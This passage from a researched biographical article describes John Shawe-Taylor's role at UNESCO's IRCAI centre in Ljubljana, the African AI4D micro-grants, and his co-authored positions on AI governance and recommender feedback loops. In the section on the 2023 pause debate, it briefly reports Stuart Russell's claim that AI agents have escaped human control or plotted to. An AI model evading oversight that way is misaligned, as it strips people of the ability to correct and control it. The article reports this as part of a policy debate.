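Slovenia planned to create the new centre by converting the Jožef Stefan Institute's Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies, headed by Mitja Jermol. Jermol spoke for the project when the agreement was signed and is now IRCAI's deputy director. GOV.SI's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science* (2020) reports him as saying that UNESCO had proposed Slovenia as the host, but according to the documents from 2019, Slovenia made the proposal and UNESCO responded.

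Shawe-Taylor's part in the founding is less clear. UNESCO's conference paper, Slovenia's note and the government's announcements from 2019 and 2020 do not mention him. GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* credits the initiative to the education ministry, whose minister, Jernej Pikalo, signed the agreement with UNESCO's Moez Chakchouk. Shawe-Taylor was director by the launch in March 2021, where he presented the centre's history and first results, according to GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI*.

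There is some indirect evidence that Shawe-Taylor had an earlier role. Slovenia's 2019 note and Orbicom's description of the UCL Chair contain an almost identical sentence about plans for "an AI research agenda and technology roadmap" and a series of scenarios for using AI. Either one text was based on the other or both came from the same source. The Chair and the centre therefore probably shared some planning, but this does not show that he wrote the proposal. It is safer to describe him as IRCAI's director, and probably one of the people who shaped it, than as its founder.

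Orlić, the centre's chief operations officer, co-wrote the announcement of its latest index of AI projects and co-directed its 2026 student competition. Orbicom names him, with Shawe-Taylor, Pérez-Ortiz and Delmiro Fernandes-Reyes, among those who have promoted AI for development in the global south, especially Africa.

IRCAI was the first category 2 centre devoted to AI. In 2023 UNESCO's General Conference approved another, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh, so older descriptions that call IRCAI the only one are out of date.

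### IRCAI's work

Some of IRCAI's reported achievements are older than the centre. GOV.SI's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in full swing* (2020) called it "fully operational" in April, about five months before the agreement between Slovenia and UNESCO took effect. The announcement credited the centre and the Jožef Stefan Institute's AI laboratory with developing the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website that tracks national AI policies. But the OECD had launched the site in February, before the agreement was signed, so most of the credit for the original work must belong to the laboratory. The centre's researchers also ran Coronavirus Watch, an online service that followed the spread of the pandemic.

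IRCAI's clearest contribution to UNESCO policy was its work on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles and policy proposals for governments. While preparing the Recommendation, UNESCO held consultations in different parts of the world. IRCAI organised one of them online from 27 to 29 July 2020, with 74 experts from 25 countries. The experts made suggestions for the draft text, and UNESCO then asked IRCAI to analyse the results of all the regional consultations.

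At the launch, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, thanked the team for leading the regional consultation. Her statement is better evidence of the team's role than IRCAI's own account, although speakers at launches usually give praise. A separate group of experts appointed by UNESCO wrote the first draft of the Recommendation. Member states then negotiated the final text, which is not legally binding, and adopted it in November 2021. IRCAI helped to collect and organise opinions about the Recommendation, but it is unknown how much its analysis changed the wording.

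IRCAI's most regular publication is the Top 100, an index of AI projects meant to advance the SDGs. Teams submit their own projects, and reviewers assess their science, effect on the SDGs, business prospects and ethics. The index has included a system in the Mexican state of Jalisco that refers patients with diabetic eye disease to specialists, and Mbaza AI, which monitors wildlife in places without reliable internet.

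The index is a useful source of examples, but a place in it does not prove that a project works on a large scale. Orlic and Polajnar write that a proof of concept or a research paper can count as evidence for the scientific part. For the SDGs, a project can qualify by measuring its impact or by providing a system that could lead to improvements. They also say the announcement is meant to bring the projects "positive press reviews and public exposure", so the Top 100 is partly a publicity scheme.

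Supporting AI in Africa is also one of IRCAI's tasks under the agreement. In 2022 the centre launched NAIXUS, a network of research centres working on AI and sustainable development. Its African members met in Ghana in September 2023, during the Deep Learning Indaba, a large African machine learning conference, according to IRCAI's *News*. Like PASCAL, NAIXUS aims to connect scattered research groups, but it organises them around development goals.

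In February 2026 IRCAI hosted the second International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, in Ljubljana. Shawe-Taylor is the olympiad's president. Before the event, IRCAI (2026) announced that 102 students from 26 countries would take part, up from about 90 at the first olympiad in Riyadh in 2024. The competition included theoretical questions and practical tasks, some on environmental and social problems.

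Two months later, on 17 April 2026, UNESCO held a consultation in Paris to prepare for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in Geneva in July. IRCAI took part by invitation, along with governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants discussed topics including poorer countries' access to computing power and human oversight of AI systems. IRCAI (2026) welcomed the discussion but mentioned no specific proposal of its own. Two other UNESCO chairholders, Susan Perry and Claudia Roda, helped to choose the main topics and draft the co-chairs' summary, according to the American University of Paris' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

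### Money, staff and renewal

IRCAI does not appear to have published a full budget. The agreement obliges Slovenia to provide the resources for the centre's administration and "proper functioning", but *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* (The Slovenia Times, 2020) reported that government money would cover only part of the cost. Most likely, Slovenia pays for the basic organisation and the centre finds outside funding for most of its projects.

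Much of that funding comes from the EU. IRCAI announced in a headline that it "secures 9 million" for RAIDO, a project on trustworthy and energy-efficient AI. RAIDO has many partners, so IRCAI's share must be smaller, but the amount is not public. The project presented its final results in November 2026 at UCL's AI centre, another link between Shawe-Taylor's two institutions.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is another important partner. It was a main sponsor of the olympiad, and it runs a fellowship with IRCAI that in 2026 offered climate start-ups up to $2 million in credits for AWS services. This could create a conflict of interest, because IRCAI also advises governments on AI. There is no evidence that AWS has influenced that advice, but without detailed accounts outsiders cannot judge how much IRCAI depends on AWS.

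IRCAI's team page lists 23 people, including one on leave. Nearly all have email addresses at the Jožef Stefan Institute. They may not all be full-time employees, and Shawe-Taylor has a half-time post at the institute. In March 2020 Jermol expected the centre to operate independently after about two years. More than six years later it still has its headquarters at the institute, whose director, Leon Cizelj, describes the centre as an important part of the institute's research environment.

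The original six-year agreement was due to expire at the end of September 2026. At an anniversary event that May, Cizelj welcomed an eight-year extension of IRCAI's UNESCO status (IRCAI, 2026). The agreement required UNESCO to evaluate the centre's contribution to its programme before any renewal, at the expense of Slovenia or the centre. No such evaluation has come to light, so although the renewal shows that UNESCO was willing to continue, it is unclear what its evaluators praised or criticised.

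The eight-year extension is not a special distinction either. In February 2026 Iceland signed an eight-year renewal for its category 2 centre, GRÓ. A second Icelandic centre, which works on languages, also received an eight-year term, according to the University of Iceland.

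## What he has said about AI, its risks and its governance

Shawe-Taylor has published little about AI policy on his own. His fullest statement is an interview he gave Synced in 2019, a year after he took up the UNESCO Chair. His later publications on the subject are co-authored: an essay on AI in Africa with one other person, an article on governance with twelve and a paper on recommendation systems with sixteen.

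### The 2019 interview

Shawe-Taylor told Synced that biased AI reflects the biases of the people whose data it learned from, who often do not notice them until a machine repeats them. Bias is easier to detect in a program than in a human manager, because researchers can give the program the same job application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name, which would be impractical with a person. He expected new methods to reduce the problem but thought "solving" was too strong a word.

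This explanation does not cover every case, because some failures come from missing data rather than from anyone's attitudes. People who suffer from prejudice also rarely need AI to discover it. He raised the problem of missing data himself when he said existing datasets were mostly Western and carried a Western view of the world. A speech program trained on English and French will not work for a Wolof speaker in Dakar, even if nobody involved was prejudiced. More recordings of Wolof would help that speaker but would not remove any prejudice in the recordings themselves.

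He was also worried about cost. Large companies could try hundreds of variants of a system until one worked, he said, but people in developing countries could afford neither the data nor the computing. He saw better theory as the remedy, since researchers who understood their methods would need fewer experiments. The companies have since moved further from that approach, training far larger models on more data. Poorer users have benefited mainly by adapting models that others paid to train, which saves money but leaves them dependent on the original developer's choices.

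Shawe-Taylor said that AI should empower people. He said that people would be bored if machines made the decisions while humans relaxed, and that he did not want people "turned into robots" directed by real ones. The distinction between empowering and replacing people is less clear in practice. For example, software that lets one radiologist read twice as many scans empowers that radiologist but may put a colleague out of work.

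When Synced asked about job losses, he replied that everyone wins if a worker gets a more interesting job, along with the training and resources to do it. That is true, but it assumes that workers will get these better jobs, which is what worried people doubt. An employer who saves money through automation does not have to offer such a job, and Shawe-Taylor did not discuss who would pay for the training or what would happen to workers who could not retrain. He did recognise that much depends on how fast people can learn new skills and how fast new jobs appear. He also hoped that people and AI together would do things that neither could do before, but whether this creates lasting jobs depends on how long the work still needs a person.

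Synced asked Shawe-Taylor whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, would hurt innovation, and he did not think so. He said the law might restrict some businesses but also drove research into systems that respect privacy. One example is federated learning, which lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2023) recommends that governments help research centres adopt the technique. However, Google researchers introduced it in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, so the law did not prompt its invention, though it increased demand for it. Privacy rules can also slow medical research, so he oversimplified in presenting the law's drawbacks as more a problem for business than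 for research.

He was most hopeful about education. In an undated statement to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, he calls it his "blue sky project" and stresses personalised delivery of good teaching materials. In the interview he went further, suggesting that AI could work out what it takes for someone to understand an idea, and could make learning exciting enough that people continue after getting their certificates. His own recommendation software, TrueLearn, predicts whether a learner will keep watching a lecture, which is a much easier problem.

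### Small grants for African researchers

Shawe-Taylor also told Synced about a new network of AI researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, which had so far held one workshop, in Nairobi. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funded the network, called AI4D Africa (for "artificial intelligence for development"). In *Artificial intelligence and development projects* (2023), an essay in the OECD's book, Shawe-Taylor and Orlić use the network to argue for what they call micro-funding. They think large projects get stuck in bureaucracy, and that small, quick grants to researchers who are free to choose their own problems achieve more.

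The grants went through the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British charity that grew out of the PASCAL2 network. Applicants had to create a dataset, pursue a new and manageable goal that could later grow, and make the work accessible to the public and other researchers. Successful projects received $5,000 to $8,000 each. One in Tanzania assessed pest damage to tomatoes from images, and another extracted key information from court judgments in Malawi. The second call, in 2020, drew 109 applications for 11 places. One winner compressed a program that detects pneumonia to run on low-powered devices, which is close to the cheaper AI Shawe-Taylor had asked for in 2019.

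Much of the other work dealt with African languages. Translation and speech software needs large collections of text or recordings, and for most of these languages there were few. The programme offered prizes of $500 to $3,000 for new datasets and then paid fellows to build larger ones. Orlic, Shawe-Taylor and Siminyu (2021), in *Outreach Programme to strengthen the AI4D Network*, their final report to IDRC, describe how this worked:

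- For Twi, a language of Ghana, ten volunteers from a local group translated English sentences at three cents each, with a target of 50,000. The whole set would therefore cost about $1,500, if these were US cents.
- For Wolof, two voice actors in Senegal were each recording 20,000 phrases for software that reads text aloud. About half the country's population cannot read.
- For Luganda, the team found a translation of *Animal Farm*, but a lawyer had written it as a free interpretation. The researchers had to decide how to match sentences that did not correspond.

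Shawe-Taylor and Orlić put the total budget for all this at 500,000 Canadian dollars over three years. They call the results "in some ways comparable" to those of PASCAL and its European successors, which had about €50 million over some 20 years, roughly twenty times as much per year.

Both men worked on the programme they were assessing, and the OECD leaves responsibility for the book's essays to their authors. Their account is good evidence of how the grants worked and what they paid for, but some of its numbers need care. The essay gives 30 language datasets as the fellowship's output, whereas the final report gives 29 researchers and nine languages. The 300 million speakers mentioned in both are all the people who speak the languages, whether or not they have used anything the fellows built. For the earlier prize competition, the essay gives a total of 35 datasets. *AI4D -- African Language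 Program* (2021) reports 52 submissions over two rounds, so the essay may cover only part of the competition.

Participation figures can also mislead. By the time of the final report, 134 data scientists had enrolled in a contest to translate French into Ewe and Fongbe, but only 11 appeared on the leaderboard. Orlic and colleagues write in the report that the project achieved all its milestones, but then list two, a conference and a travel fund, that it missed because of COVID-19. Moving the conference money to the 11 small projects was sensible, but it departed from the original plan.

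The hardest claim to check is that the small grants "helped unlock" much larger ones. IDRC and Sweden's aid agency started a partnership worth 20 million Canadian dollars in 2020, and AI4D entered a second phase in 2024. Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (2025), values the programme at £63.6 million including IDRC's share in its first annual review of that phase, and scores its outputs A+. The funders were evidently satisfied, but IDRC had also paid for the small grants, and AI was attracting money everywhere in those years. Nobody seems to have compared the recipients with similar researchers who were turned down, though the 98 unsuccessful applications of 2020 might have made that possible.

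### Governance instead of a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two months later Shawe-Taylor and twelve others published a response, *From fear to action* (Baum, Bryson and colleagues, 2023). They welcomed the discussion but rejected the pause: "What is needed is not a pause in development, but governance."

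They argued that a pause would not in itself make AI safer or fairer. Existing models would go on affecting jobs and spreading disinformation even if nobody trained a larger one, and a threshold set at GPT-4 would not cover harmful systems below it. They wanted regulators to enforce accountability and transparency from development through to use, and researchers to develop ways of auditing language models. They said AI should meet the same safety and liability requirements as any other product. They also asked whether the public should own some large language models, so that a few companies would not control the technology. They favoured opening generative AI to outside researchers.

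The article is most controversial on loss of control. Baum and colleagues thought the biggest risk was that "relatively weak AI systems" would do economic and social damage through irresponsible use, not that a very capable system would escape control. They accepted rational debate about the long term but thought that speculation about catastrophe distracted from present problems. They did not estimate how likely or severe either kind of harm would be, which makes the two hard to rank.

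Supporters of a pause were concerned with a different problem. In The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*, Russell argued that the necessary safeguards would require changes to the technical foundations of AI, and that there might not be enough time to make them. He complained that the British government was treating the industry as though it made cars. Regulators can require brakes on cars because engineers know how to build them, but they cannot usefully require a safeguard that nobody has invented. A six-month pause would hardly have been long enough to invent one, and the leading companies did not stop.

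The letter itself called for developers and policy-makers to speed up work on governance, so the choice between a pause and governance was also less stark than the article suggests. The disagreement was about whether training should continue in the meantime. Baum and colleagues pointed to rules already under way at the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, and disclosed in a footnote that several of them had worked with these organisations. Such rules have democratic legitimacy, but they take years to agree on and apply, and new models appear every few months.

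Parts of the article are out of date. It advises an "abundance of caution" in using language models to write software, because code that is almost correct can do more damage than code that obviously fails. That reason still holds, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Loss of control is also less speculative than it was in 2023. In February 2026, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), Russell told a conference in Paris co-hosted by UNESCO that the behaviour of AI systems and their test results should prompt policy-makers to act. The problems he described included AI agents that escaped human control or plotted to do so.

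Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI, coordinated the writing of the 2023 article, and all thirteen authors declared equal contributions. It is fair to conclude that Shawe-Taylor preferred governance to a pause in spring 2023, but the ranking of risks is the group's joint position, and nothing shows how strongly he held it or whether he still does.

### Recommendation systems and feedback loops

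Shawe-Taylor's other joint publication on AI and society, *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023), is about recommenders, the programs that suggest videos, products or driving routes. It first appeared in 2023 and was published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. The paper describes a loop in which a recommender is trained on people's choices, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices become new training data.

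Their example from everyday life is Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers from congested highways onto Leonia's narrow streets. The route was quicker for any one driver, but so many took it that residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps' suggestions changed the traffic, which then affected the next suggestions.

The paper also discusses a simulation of predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, which shows how such a loop can distort the data. If two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records happen to show six crimes in one and four in the other, a program that sends officers wherever the records are higher will choose the first. The officers discover crimes only there, so the count becomes seven to four, then eight to four. The program seems more and more justified, although both districts still have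 the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues reduced the effect by making the program less likely to send officers back as the crimes they discovered entered the data.

This complicates what Shawe-Taylor said about bias in 2019. A program in such a loop does more than reflect society, because it helps produce the evidence it learns from and can turn a small chance difference into a large one.

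Loops can also affect variety in ways that are easy to miss. A shop's recommender may lead each customer to buy a wider range of music while the customers as a group buy a narrower one. If a hundred people each discover the same three new albums, each person's collection becomes more varied but also more like everyone else's. Language models trained on other models' text can also gradually produce less varied language.

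Pedreschi and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for the full loop. Most studies measure how suggestions affect people or how people's choices affect the program, but not both over many rounds. Researchers outside the platforms seldom know what a user saw before making a choice or how often a company retrains its system. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that results are often contradictory because studies use different data and methods. Keeping the users in an experiment separate from those in the comparison group is also difficult.

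Some of the paper's remedies are political. Its seventeen authors want outside researchers to be able to run experiments on the platforms, and governments to encourage companies to assess the social effects of their recommenders, as they already do for pollution and the side effects of drugs. Borrowing from Marx, they ask who owns the "means of recommendation" and suggest spreading ownership among many smaller companies. Each company would have less power, but the loop would remain, since a small navigation app can also send all its users down the same street. Shawe-Taylor put his name to these proposals, but no statement of his own on breaking up technology companies has been found.

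### Statements since 2024

Shawe-Taylor's recent remarks have been brief and mostly about ethics, education and cooperation. In a recorded interview, AIoDP's *John Shawe-Taylor* (2024), he discussed how European research could draw on the continent's cultural diversity. In February 2025 he co-led a workshop on AI ethics and education for democracy during the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to IRCAI (2025). A year later, before the student olympiad in Ljubljana, he said that the competition would test participants' grasp of ethics as well as their technical skills. IRCAI reported that he called for a new generation of professionals who would develop "socially and environmentally responsible technologies". In May 2026 he spoke in favour of international cooperation on ethical and inclusive AI in education, at an event for the chair that Wayne Holmes shares with Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National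 University.

Few people would disagree with any of this, but it does not settle the difficult choices. For instance, he did not explain what a responsible developer should do when an employer wants to release a system too early.

There is no known statement by Shawe-Taylor alone about human extinction, loss of control or superintelligence. The titles of his recorded talks on VideoLectures are about subjects such as education and kernel methods, and none mentions these risks. He may still have discussed them in a talk or signed an open letter about them. His opinion can't be inferred from those of his associates, because they disagree with one another. The experts who supported the 2026 olympiad included both Russell, who signed the call for a pause, and Dignum, who coordinated the article against it.
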